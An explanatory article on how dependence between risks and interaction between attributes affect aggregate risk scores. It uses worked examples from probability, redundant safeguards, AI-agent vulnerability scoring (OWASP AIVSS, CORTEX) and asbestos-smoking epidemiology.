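# Combining interacting risks: how dependence changes an aggregate risk score

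## Risk scores, dependence and interaction

Risk aggregation is the combining of several ratings or probabilities into one figure for a whole system. An assessor might rate an AI assistant from 1 to 5 on its access to private data, rate it again on its ability to send messages to outsiders, and add the two. A reactor engineer might multiply the failure probabilities of two pumps to get the chance of losing both. These calculations give the right answer only if the risks are related in the way that adding or multiplying requires, and often they are not. For example, one power cut can stop both pumps, and access to private data can lead to a leak when the assistant can also send messages out.

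Most technical definitions of risk go back to Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which defines risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each set of answers is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the complete set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same questions as its official definition of risk, which its *Probabilistic risk analysis* calls the "risk triplet". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies the definition to AI, where risk combines the likelihood of events that AI causes or worsens with the severity of their outcomes.

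Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" and preferred "probability *and* consequence". Multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance of losing €100 million the same score as a certain loss of €100, though few people would treat the two alike. They proposed a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The analyst builds it by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst. When the curves of two designs cross, neither design is simply riskier. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that an analyst can reduce a curve to a single number to rank designs, but warned that this loses a great deal of information.

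An aggregate risk score is a number computed from several inputs, usually ratings of attributes. An attribute is one feature of the system that somebody rates for risk separately, such as its access to private data.

### What "interacting" can mean

When people call two risks "interacting", they may be referring to the events, the harm or their own knowledge, and a remedy for one of these does not fix the others.

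Two events are dependent if learning that one has happened changes the chance of the other. A power cut puts out a house's lights and stops its electric heating, so a family that has lost one has probably lost the other. Dependence is positive when events tend to happen together, as here, and negative when one makes the other less likely. To account for dependence, an analyst has to estimate the chance of both events happening, usually by looking for a shared cause. Refining the separate ratings doesn't help, because each may already be correct.

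Two attributes interact when the harm from both together differs from what their separate effects predict. For example, sleeping pills and alcohol taken together can stop a person's breathing at doses that would only cause drowsiness if each were taken alone. How often people combine them does not show how dangerous the combination is, so someone has to study their joint effect. The scoring rule then needs a term for the pair as well as one for each attribute.

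Estimates are correlated when they would be wrong in the same direction because they rest on the same data, expert or assumption. A cook whose kitchen scale reads a tenth too low uses too much flour and too much sugar. The flour and sugar don't affect each other, but the errors in measuring them are connected. *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem*, Orloff and Bloom's lecture notes for a course at MIT, gives an everyday example: a "fact" heard from several people gains credibility until it turns out that they all got it from one source.

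Kaplan and Garrick distinguished "frequency", how often something would happen in repeated trials, from "probability", a state of knowledge about it. Their example was a Los Angeles man who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox, put there by others. Asked whether reaching in was risky, he would have answered "of course not", while anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. This distinction helps to separate dependence, which is a feature of how the pumps or safeguards behave, from correlated estimates, which are a feature of what the analyst knows about them. Correlated estimates should therefore be dealt with when handling uncertainty. If the scale may be off by a tenth, the calculation should allow for the flour and sugar measurements both being off by a tenth together, or the cook should weigh the sugar on another scale.

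Nuclear engineers call this "state-of-knowledge correlation", and EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, has also recorded the variant "epistemic correlation". Wilson and Hunt (2000) complained of a misunderstanding among risk assessors over the word "correlated". They proposed calling two components "correlated" only when analysts derive their failure rates from the same data distribution, which is different from statistical correlation. NRC guidance from 2017 requires analysts to include the effect in the risk calculation or justify leaving it out as negligible.

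All of this can occur in one pair of pumps. If the pumps share a power supply, their failures are dependent. The failures interact if losing one pump requires only a repair but losing both destroys the reactor core. And if the engineer took both failure rates from the same old table of test results, a flaw in the table would make both rates wrong.

### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

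A marginal probability is the chance of one event taken alone, whatever happens with the others. A joint probability is the chance that several events all happen. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has occurred, and it ties the other two together:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Orloff and Bloom illustrate this with two cards drawn from an ordinary deck. The marginal probability that the second card is a spade is 1/4, the same as for the first, since any card in the deck is equally likely to come second. But if the first card was a spade, only 12 of the remaining 51 are spades, so the conditional probability falls to 12/51, or about 0.235. The joint probability of two spades is 1/4 × 12/51 = 1/17. Multiplying the two marginal probabilities would give 1/16, which is slightly too high because the dependence is negative.

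Independence is the case in which the conditional probability equals the marginal one, and then (and only then) the joint probability is the plain product:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Checking pairs of events for independence can miss dependence among three or more. For example, two fair coin tosses define three events: the first coin shows heads, the second shows heads, and the two match. Each event has probability 1/2 and every pair is independent, but knowing whether any two occurred determines whether the third did. All three occur when both coins show heads, which has probability 1/4, while the product of the marginals is 1/8.

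Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It equals their covariance, which is the average product of their deviations from their means, divided by the product of their standard deviations. *Covariance and Correlation*, by Orloff and Bloom, shows how a shared component can produce correlation. If X is the number of heads in the first two of three coin flips and Y is the number in the last two, their correlation is 1/2 because the middle flip counts towards both.

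Independent quantities always have zero correlation, but quantities with zero correlation can still be dependent. In Orloff and Bloom's example, X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and Y is X squared. The mean of X is 0, and the products of X and Y are −8, −1, 0, 1 and 8, which also average to 0, so the covariance and correlation are both 0. Yet anybody who knows X knows Y with certainty. Correlation measures only linear association, and Y is large at both extremes of X, so the negative and positive halves cancel. Similarly, if a component breaks down in both severe cold and severe heat, its failures may show little correlation with temperature even though they depend on it.

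Zero correlation implies independence for two events that either happen or don't, but graded quantities such as the size of a loss can be uncorrelated and still dependent.

### Two safeguards

Take a system with two safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail 1/100 × 1/100 of the time, or 1 time in 10,000. If a single cause accounts for every failure, and always disables both, then both fail 1 time in 100. Over 10,000 occasions the two cases look like this:

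| Outcome | Independent failures | One cause disables both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fails | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Only the first fails | 99 | 0 |
| Only the second fails | 99 | 0 |
| Both fail | 1 | 100 |

In both columns, each safeguard fails 100 times in 10,000. An assessor who tests the safeguards separately, however carefully, therefore gives the two systems identical ratings, although one is 100 times as likely to fail totally. Separate tests don't measure the conditional probability that the second safeguard fails once the first has failed, which is 1 in 100 in one system and 1 in the other. Intermediate cases and even negative dependence are also possible. Weak positive dependence is enough to raise the risk substantially. With a correlation of only 0.1 between the two failures, the chance of both is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00109, about eleven times the figure for independent failures.

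The gap between independent and correlated failures widens as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 against ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the probability that they all fail is 0.0000000001. If their failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, ten times that of the single technique. Dung and Mai also examine which of seven failure modes affect each of seven approaches to making AI systems safe. They tentatively conclude, on theoretical grounds, that the approaches share many of these failure modes.

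Software experiments have measured dependence between failures. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority answer, in the hope that the teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programmers at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide on missile launches from radar data. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

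The ratio of 3.7 understates how tightly the failures cluster. Roughly three quarters of the predicted coincidences come from one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and so would often have overlapped with others by chance. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, about 5 coincidences would be expected if failures were independent, but the experiment produced 419. The main reason was that many programs computed the circle that passes through three points, where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

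Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 of the million inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the same programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one input, so dependence removed about a third of the reduction that voting could have brought. This result comes from a single specification that involves awkward geometry. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a broader test by Nogueira and colleagues, covering 224 problems and twelve models. In that test, a majority vote of five programs captured less than half of the reliability gain that independence would have allowed.

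Human errors can also share a cause as ordinary as an operator falling ill. When an accident sequence contains several human errors, the NRC's guidance therefore suggests a combined probability of at least 1 in 100,000, even if the product of their separate probabilities is smaller.

### Which question the number answers

What an aggregate is meant to measure determines whether dependence matters, and in which direction. Suppose that each safeguard failure costs €1 million, whether or not the other safeguard fails.

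The average loss is the sum of each probability times its damage, which TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives as the expected value. It is €20,000 per occasion in both systems. Dependence does not change it because each failure costs the same whether or not the other occurs. If harm arose only when both safeguards failed, as with two locks on one door, the average loss would differ between the systems by a factor of 100.

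The chance that anything goes wrong is 1.99 percent if the failures are independent and 1 percent if one cause disables both. Positive dependence lowers this chance because the same number of failures falls on fewer occasions. That is an improvement for someone who has to send out a repair crew at the first fault.

The chance that everything goes wrong rises instead, from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, and that is the figure that matters if the safeguards back each other up.

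Measuring the size of a very bad outcome requires a definition of "very bad". Banks and insurers often use value at risk, the smallest loss that has a stated probability of not being exceeded. At 99.5 percent, it is €1 million for the independent safeguards and €2 million for the pair with the common cause. At 99 percent, the order reverses: it is still €1 million for the independent pair but zero for the other, because that pair's disaster happens on one occasion in a hundred, just outside the 99 percent that the measure covers.

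## What sums, averages, maxima and products assume

Most assessors combine ratings or probabilities by adding them, averaging them, taking the highest, multiplying a likelihood by an impact, or calculating the chance that at least one thing goes wrong. Each rule gives an exact answer to some question, under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### Sums

If the numbers are expected (average) losses in the same unit, such as euros, then adding them is exactly right, however strongly the events depend on one another. Let X be next year's loss from one cause and Y the loss from another, and let p(x, y) be the joint probability of each pair of values. The average total loss is

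E[X + Y] = Σ (x + y) p(x, y) = Σ x p(x, y) + Σ y p(x, y) = E[X] + E[Y]

The last step works because adding up p(x, y) over every value of y gives the marginal probability of x, so the joint probabilities drop out. A shop that loses on average €30,000 a year to theft and €20,000 to storms loses on average €50,000 a year to both, even if thieves come mostly after storms have broken the windows. This is why the two pairs of safeguards in the previous section had the same average loss.

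Adding expected losses assumes that two events together cause a loss equal to the sum of the losses each would cause alone. Suppose a warehouse holds €100,000 of stock, and a fire and a flood each have a 1 in 10 chance of destroying all of it in a given year. Adding the expected losses gives €20,000, but the owner can't lose the same stock twice. The expected loss is €19,000 if fire and flood are independent, and €10,000 if they always happen together.

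Harms can also compound. Suppose losing one of two suppliers costs a factory €10,000, losing both costs €1 million, and each supplier fails in 1 year out of 10. Adding the expected losses from each supplier gives €2,000 a year, but the true expected loss is €11,800 if the suppliers fail independently and €100,000 if they always fail together. So dependence changes the expected loss when harms don't simply add. It also affects other measures, such as value at risk, which can't generally be summed across risks even when the harms add.

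Adding ratings instead of losses also leads to double counting. Suppose an assessor gives an AI assistant points for reading email, for reading private data and for reading customer records. The customer records are private data and arrive by email, so one leak is counted three times. Splitting an attribute in two raises the score of an unchanged system, and merging two attributes lowers it. To avoid this, the assessor has to define the attributes so that each possible harm counts once.

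### Averages and maxima

Dividing a sum by the number of attributes gives an average, and a weighted average multiplies each rating by a weight first, with weights that add to 1. Three systems, each with three attributes rated out of 10, show what the common rules can and cannot tell apart:

| Ratings | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1, 1 | 11 | 3.67 | 9 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 11 | 3.67 | 4 |
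| 9, 9, 9 | 27 | 9 | 9 |

A system rated 9, 1, 1 has one severe risk and a system rated 4, 4, 3 has none, yet their sums and averages are identical. Low ratings on some attributes hide a high rating on another, which is called averaging away. An average can also fall when nothing has become safer. If the assessor adds a fourth attribute to the first system and rates it 1, the average drops to 3.0, while the sum rises to 12.

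Weights help only if the assessor knows beforehand where the severe risk will be. If the first attribute gets half the weight and the others get a quarter each, the system rated 9, 1, 1 scores 5.0 and the one rated 4, 4, 3 scores 3.75. But a system rated 1, 9, 1 scores 3.0 and ranks last.

A weighted average is right when the weights are shares of a real quantity, such as distance. If a van drives 90 percent of its distance on motorways, where it has 1 accident per million kilometres, and 10 percent in towns, where it has 5, its overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 accidents per million kilometres. Averaging also makes sense when several people rate the same attribute and make different mistakes. Neither average combines separate dangers that are present at once.

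The maximum preserves the score of the most severe risk. It suits a case like a burglar who will try the easiest of a house's three doors, because strengthening the other two changes nothing. But it can't distinguish one severe risk from three, and it doesn't reflect an accumulation of moderate ones. Ten independent risks of 10 percent each have a maximum of 10 percent, but the chance that at least one occurs is 65 percent.

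### The chance that at least one thing goes wrong

That 65 percent comes from multiplying the chances that each thing does not happen and subtracting the result from 1:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If any one of several independent events with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ would cause the same bad outcome, the probability of that outcome is 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ). For example, if a phone stops working when its battery, screen or radio fails, and these failures have independent chances of 1, 2 and 3 percent, the phone stops working with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 5.9 percent.

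As with the two safeguards, a shared cause makes the true chance lower than the formula gives. If ten laptops in an office each have a 1 percent chance of catching a virus this month, the formula gives a 9.6 percent chance of at least one infection. But if the only threat is a single malicious update that reaches all ten, the true chance is 1 percent.

Even an assessor who chooses a rule for convenience is assuming something about how the risks depend on each other. Suppose one risk has a probability of 20 percent and another 10 percent. If they can never happen together, the chance of at least one is their sum, 30 percent. If they are independent, it is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28 percent. If the less likely risk only ever happens along with the other, it is the maximum, 20 percent.

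### Likelihood times impact, and scales that only rank

Multiplying likelihood by impact gives the expected loss from a single event with a known probability and a fixed damage. The product can be wrong when one likelihood and one impact represent several events of different sizes. Suppose a town has a small flood in 1 year out of 10, costing €10,000, and a large one in 1 year out of 100, costing €1 million. The expected loss is €1,000 + €10,000 = €11,000 a year. An assessor who treats both floods as one risk, with a total likelihood of 0.11 and an average damage of €505,000, gets €55,550. This is five times too high because the more expensive flood is rarer, and the simple average ignores that link between damage and likelihood.

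Most risk registers multiply a likelihood rating from 1 to 5 by an impact rating from 1 to 5, rather than a probability by an amount in euros. These ratings usually give only a ranking. A four-star hotel is better than a two-star one, but the stars don't mean it is twice as good. Statisticians call this kind of scale ordinal. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts.

Many organisations define their rating steps as powers of ten. Suppose likelihood runs from 1 in 100,000 (rated 1) to 1 in 10 (rated 5), and impact from €1,000 (rated 1) to €10 million (rated 5). A risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 has an expected loss of €100 and a product of 5. A risk with likelihood 2 and impact 3 has an expected loss of €10 but a product of 6, so it ranks higher. Adding the ratings puts the two risks in the right order, because each rating is a logarithm and adding logarithms is the same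 as multiplying the original quantities.

If the steps have no definition, arithmetic on them has no fixed meaning. Suppose one system is rated 5 and 1 and another is rated 3 and 3, so both sum to 6. Renumbering the five categories as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 keeps their order, but the first system's sum becomes 11 and the second's stays at 6. Renumbering them as 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 also keeps their order, but the first system's sum becomes 7 and the second's becomes 8. Ranking systems by their maximum gives the same result under any such renumbering, provided that a 5 on one attribute is as bad as a 5 on another.

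### A worked case: the OWASP score for AI agents

OWASP, a software security non-profit, has developed an Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents. These agents pursue goals by taking actions through tools such as email or a code interpreter. AIVSS starts from CVSS, the security industry's standard 0-to-10 rating of a software flaw, and adjusts it for ten attributes of the agent.

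The ten factors in version 0.8 are the agent's freedom to act without human approval, the reach of its tools, its reliance on natural-language instructions, its use of context, its unpredictability, its opacity, its memory, its ability to change identity, its links to other agents and its ability to modify itself. The assessor rates each one 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds the ratings into a factor sum between 0 and 10. Version 0.5 had nearly the same list, with goal-driven planning in place of natural-language instructions.

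The two versions combine the factor sum with the CVSS score in different ways. Version 0.5 averages them:

Score = (CVSS + factor sum) / 2 × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier reflects whether attackers already have a way to exploit the flaw, and it is 0.97 by default. OWASP chose the average to give the flaw and the agent equal weight. Version 0.8 adds an uplift instead:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

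Score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

Here the agent's attributes close part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. The mitigation factor runs from 1, for weak safeguards or none, down to 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP scored the same ten kinds of risk in both versions:

| Risk | CVSS | Factor sum, v0.5 | Score, v0.5 | Factor sum, v0.8 | Score, v0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
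| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 8.3, then 9.4 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
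| Untraceability | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

In the supply-chain row, averaging hides a severe risk. There, a state-backed attacker slips code into a popular open-source library, and the code takes over the host computer as soon as the agent starts. CVSS rates the flaw 9.3 (critical), but version 0.5 scores it 5.0 (medium) because the agent's own features contribute little to the attack. OWASP defended this at the time, writing that the low factor sum "correctly moderates the very high CVSS score", but the attacker controls the whole machine even when the factor sum is low.

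Version 0.8 scores the same attack 9.7, and both the formula and the ratings contributed to the change. Putting the old factor sum into the new formula gives 9.4, and putting the new factor sum into the old formula gives 7.7. The factor sum rose from 1.0 to 6.5 even though the scenario had barely changed, which suggests the ratings may be unreliable.

The new formula can't pull a severe flaw below its CVSS score unless safeguards are in place, which is a clear improvement. With both multipliers set to 1, it is also the rule for "at least one thing goes wrong" in another form:

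Score / 10 = 1 − (1 − CVSS / 10) × (1 − factor sum / 10)

The flaw and the agent therefore enter the score like two independent causes of one bad outcome. That fits poorly with OWASP's explanation that an agent's abilities are "force multipliers" for a flaw. Its example is a database flaw that is dangerous in a passive reporting tool and catastrophic in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor. If that is how the harm arises, the agent's abilities should add most where the flaw is worst, but in the formula they add least there. One extra point of factor sum raises the score of a flaw rated 2.1 by 0.77 and that of a flaw rated 9.4 by 0.06. Taken literally, the formula implies that removing the flaw behind goal manipulation altogether would lower the score only from 7.1 to 6.3. OWASP accepts part of this, advising that when the uplift greatly exceeds the CVSS score, the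 remedy is to restrict the agent as well as patch the flaw.

Scores also cluster at the top of the scale. In version 0.5, the ten risks scored from 3.0 to 8.7, with four in the high band, five in the medium and one in the low. In version 0.8, seven are critical and three are high.

Some of the points count the same fact twice. For cascading failures, the CVSS rating is high partly because the damage spreads to downstream agents, and the assessors then gave a full point for links to other agents. Without that point, the score would be 9.1 instead of 9.4. An attribute also adds the same amount to the factor sum whichever others are present, whereas some other schemes use rules that flag dangerous combinations.

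OWASP added a caveat to version 0.8 that the scores are ordinal, so the step from 5.0 to 6.0 does not mean the same as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It warns users not to average scores across findings and advises them to read the severity band and ignore the decimals, so that 9.4 and 9.7 count as equal. This is sound advice for reading the output, but the band still comes from adding ten three-step ratings and multiplying the result.

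Changing one rating can move a risk into a different severity band. Memory manipulation, for example, scores 8.9, which is high but just below critical. Raising its rating for changeable identity from 0 to 0.5, the rating assessors gave it in version 0.5, would lift the score to 9.1 and make the risk critical. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method, in which users answer a series of questions to reach a decision, to use alongside the score.

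Version 0.8 of AIVSS appears to be the latest. Huang (2026) announced it on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

### What other AI frameworks do

Few official frameworks offer a formula to examine in this way. *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (2024) looked at twelve official frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and AI institutes. The search started with countries that had at least five AI laws or policies in an OECD database, then moved to the websites of the EU institutions and earlier reviews. It excluded purely academic proposals, company publications, and documents that only state principles or ask questions.

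The researchers compared the frameworks on four points: how each defines risk and how much of it a user may accept, whether the setting where the AI operates affects the aggregation, whether the framework puts numbers on individual risks, and how detailed its guidance on aggregation is. Half of the frameworks guided users to assign numbers to some risks, mostly by attaching points to verbal categories, and only four relied entirely on qualitative scales. Far fewer explained how to combine the numbers, with only four frameworks giving a quantitative rule. Two of these took the maximum, one averaged, and one added and subtracted sets of scores.

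None of the four used weights to adapt the result to the application. The frameworks that allowed for context gave only general instructions and left the weighing to the assessor. The researchers concluded that no fixed scheme could suit every use of AI, and recommended combining shared lists of technical failures with weights set separately for each field. They discussed trade-offs, where reducing one risk increases another, but did not compare whether the frameworks allow for dependence between risks.

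That was the position in May 2024. The EU AI Act has since taken effect, but it sorts AI systems into broad tiers and does not score their separate weaknesses. More detailed formulas have come from security groups such as OWASP and from academics. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a score that combines several of the rules above. They sorted more than 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities and rated each group for likelihood (L), according to how often it appears among the incidents, and for impact (I). They then compress the product onto a scale from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average with five ratings of the system's surroundings:

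U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

Score = 0.35 U + 0.15 C + 0.15 G + 0.10 T + 0.10 E + 0.15 R

Here k sets how steeply the curve rises, C is the sensitivity of the context, G is the level of governance, T is technical exposure, E is public exposure and R is the risk that remains after safeguards.

The curve flattens towards the top, so it compresses differences between the most serious risks, although Muhammad and colleagues describe it as amplifying those risks. Raising the product from 3 to 8 lifts U from 0.302 to 0.617, while raising it from 20 to 25, the highest possible value, lifts U only from 0.909 to 0.950.

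The weighted average causes a larger distortion. For a general-purpose chatbot, the five ratings of the setting add 0.438 to every vulnerability's score. Two groups with a likelihood rating of 0 therefore still score 0.438, more than half of the table's highest score, 0.770. A rating of 0 here means rare among the incidents, not impossible, since the two groups account for five incidents between them. Even so, a sensitive setting adds risk only when a failure occurs, and a formula that multiplied the likelihood by the setting would reflect this.

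The method also reruns the calculation 10,000 times with slightly different inputs to show how uncertain the score is. This shows how much the score depends on the ratings, but not whether adding was the right way to combine them. Users can change the weights, though Muhammad and colleagues leave weights for particular fields, such as healthcare, to future work.

### Why crude sums can still predict well

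A long line of psychology research supports simple scores. Robyn Dawes summarised it in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A linear model is a weighted sum of predictors. Dawes called it "proper" if a statistical method had chosen the weights to fit past data, and "improper" if the weights were equal or came from intuition. Proper models were already known to predict better than expert judgement, and Dawes showed that improper ones often did too.

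In one of the studies, people predicted the grades of graduate students from ten pieces of information about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Adding up the same information with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 from regression weights fitted to one group of students and applied to another. Unlike equal weights, fitted weights reflect accidents of the sample they come from. People are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but a sum combines those facts more consistently than people do.

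The result holds only if each predictor pushes the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the others, so that more of it is always worse or always better. Many interactions meet this condition, and a sum then still ranks most cases in roughly the right order, though it misjudges the size of the effect. A sum fails when the direction changes with the other predictors. A blood-thinning drug, for example, helps a patient with a clot but endangers one who is bleeding, so no single weight for the drug suits both. The predictors also need comparable units, so Dawes standardised them before adding them.

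A high correlation shows that a score orders ordinary cases well, but not that a score of 7 is acceptable. Correlation stays the same if every score doubles, and it can be high even if the model misses the few cases in which several attributes combine to cause a disaster. A sum is therefore better suited to deciding which of fifty systems to inspect first than to declaring one of them safe.

Dawes could also check the predictions against grades that students had received. The AI scores have no comparable record yet. In version 0.5, OWASP wrote that it had "adjusted" the factor sums "to align with the specified risk ranking", so the close match between its scores and its experts' ranking is not evidence that the formula works. In version 0.8, OWASP calls the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, provisional and plans to calibrate it once organisations report how well their safeguards perform.

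## Attributes that change each other's effect

Adding ratings assumes that an attribute contributes the same amount of risk whatever else is present, which is false when attributes interact. Depending on the scale the analyst uses to measure the effect, the same data can show a very large interaction or almost none. The standard example is lung cancer among people who both smoked and worked with asbestos.

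### Asbestos and smoking

In 1979 Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman published lung cancer death rates for American insulation workers, who handled asbestos, and for a comparison group who did not. VCU (Virginia Commonwealth University) reprints the age-standardised figures in its teaching material:

| Group | Deaths per 100,000 man-years | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither asbestos nor smoking | 11 | 1.0 |
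| Asbestos only | 58 | 5.2 |
| Smoking only | 123 | 10.9 |
| Both | 602 | 53.2 |

The relative risk is each group's death rate divided by the rate for people with neither exposure. The published ratios differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded rates, evidently because the researchers divided before rounding. To two decimals, the relative risks are 5.17 for asbestos alone and 10.85 for smoking alone.

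Asbestos alone adds 4.17 times the baseline risk and smoking alone adds 9.85 times, so if the two effects add, the combined risk should be 1 + 4.17 + 9.85 = 15.0 times the baseline. If they multiply, asbestos raises anyone's risk 5.17-fold, smoker or not, and the combined risk should be 5.17 × 10.85 = 56.1 times the baseline. The observed figure, 53.2, is three and a half times the additive prediction and 5 percent below the multiplicative one. Whether an analyst reports a very large interaction or almost none therefore depends on whether they expect risks to add or to multiply.

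The disagreement is built into the arithmetic. If two factors alone have relative risks a and b, the additive prediction is a + b − 1 and the multiplicative prediction is a × b. The gap between them is

a × b − (a + b − 1) = (a − 1) × (b − 1)

which is zero only if one of the factors has no effect by itself. Two factors that both affect the risk therefore interact on at least one of the scales, a point that *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* also makes. Anyone who reports "no interaction" has to name the scale.

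### Measuring the excess

The usual measure of interaction on the additive scale is the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

RERI = RR(both) − RR(first only) − RR(second only) + 1

The relative excess risk due to interaction is zero when the excess risks add, positive when the combined excess is greater than their sum and negative when it is smaller. For the insulation workers it is 53.2 − 5.17 − 10.85 + 1 = 38.2. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019) breaks the total of 53 into 1 for the background risk, 4 for asbestos, 10 for smoking and 38 for the interaction.

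Researchers often report two related numbers, as in *Synergy and Attenuation of Work-Related Factors in Musculoskeletal Disorders*, a study of Korean workers. The attributable proportion is the RERI divided by the joint relative risk. The synergy index is the joint excess risk divided by the sum of the separate excess risks, and an index of 1 means that the risks add. For asbestos and smoking, the attributable proportion is 72 percent and the synergy index is 52.2 / 14.02 = 3.7.

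All three measures assume that each factor raises the risk. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* warns against using the RERI with protective factors, so an analyst would need to recode "wears a mask" as "wears no mask" first. With three factors, the analyst also has to subtract the part due to pairs of factors before calling the remainder a three-way interaction.

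The right scale depends on the decision. Suppose a health department can remove asbestos from the workplaces of either 100,000 smokers or 100,000 non-smokers. At the death rates above, this would eventually prevent 479 deaths a year among the smokers or 47 among the non-smokers. The multiplicative scale does not show this difference, because asbestos multiplies the risk about fivefold in both groups. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* therefore calls the additive scale more relevant to prevention, but notes that guidelines suggest reporting both.

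The same figures show why nobody can divide an interaction fairly between its causes. Among smoking insulators, removing asbestos would prevent 80 percent of the deaths and removing smoking would prevent 90 percent. The shares add up to 170 percent because most of the deaths require both causes, so removing either one prevents them. An assessor who tries to assign each attribute its own share of a risk score will run into the same problem.

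According to *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, neither the additive nor the multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism. For asbestos and smoking, the evidence of a mechanism comes from laboratory work. Klebe and colleagues describe experiments in which asbestos fibres helped lung cells take up the carcinogens in smoke, and smoke hindered the lungs from clearing the fibres.

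### What later studies found

Later studies mostly find that the joint risk from asbestos and smoking exceeds the sum of their separate risks, but they differ on by how much. Klebe and colleagues cite a review by Lee that found a more than additive effect in 30 of 31 datasets and no overall departure from the multiplicative model. Olsson, Vermeulen and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis*, combined 14 case-control studies from Europe and Canada, with 16,901 lung cancer patients and 20,965 controls. In men, the joint effect was more than additive for every major type of lung cancer and did not differ detectably from multiplicative. In women, who had lower exposures, the more than additive effect was clear only for squamous-cell cancer.

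*Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, reports odds ratios of 1.70 for asbestos alone, 5.65 for smoking alone and 8.70 for both. Odds ratios are close to relative risks when a disease is rare. Adding predicts 6.35 and multiplying predicts 9.61, so the observed value lies between the two, nearer the product. The synergy index is 1.44 (95 percent confidence interval 1.26 to 1.77). The effect of asbestos alone is much weaker here than among the insulators, and the two predictions are only 3.3 apart instead of 41, so it takes far more data to tell them apart.

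The form of the interaction can differ even within one group of workers. In a later study of 2,377 North American insulators, which Klebe and colleagues summarise, the relative risk was 3.6 for asbestos without asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), 10.3 for smoking and 14.4 for both. That is close to the additive prediction of 12.9 and far below the multiplicative prediction of 37.1. For insulators with asbestosis, the relative risk was 7.4 without smoking and 36.8 with it. The additive prediction is 16.7 and the multiplicative prediction is 76.2, so this group fits neither rule. Klebe and colleagues regard asbestosis mainly as a sign of heavy exposure, which would mean that the form of the interaction changes with the dose.

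Some of the disagreement is only about words. Klebe and colleagues write that a study of British asbestos workers "confirmed a multiplicative interaction", while *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* reports none in such workers. The two statements are compatible because the term means that the joint risk equals the product of the separate risks in the first, and that it differs from that product in the second.

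The second review also found neither an additive nor a multiplicative interaction among Quebec miners. If smoking and asbestos both cause lung cancer, their risks cannot both exactly add and exactly multiply, so the data were probably too sparse to rule out either. Liddell, who studied these miners, argued that the risks add. Lee analysed the same data in two ways and found no real departure from multiplication. Detecting an interaction takes a much larger sample than detecting the effect of one exposure, so not finding one is weak evidence that the risks add.

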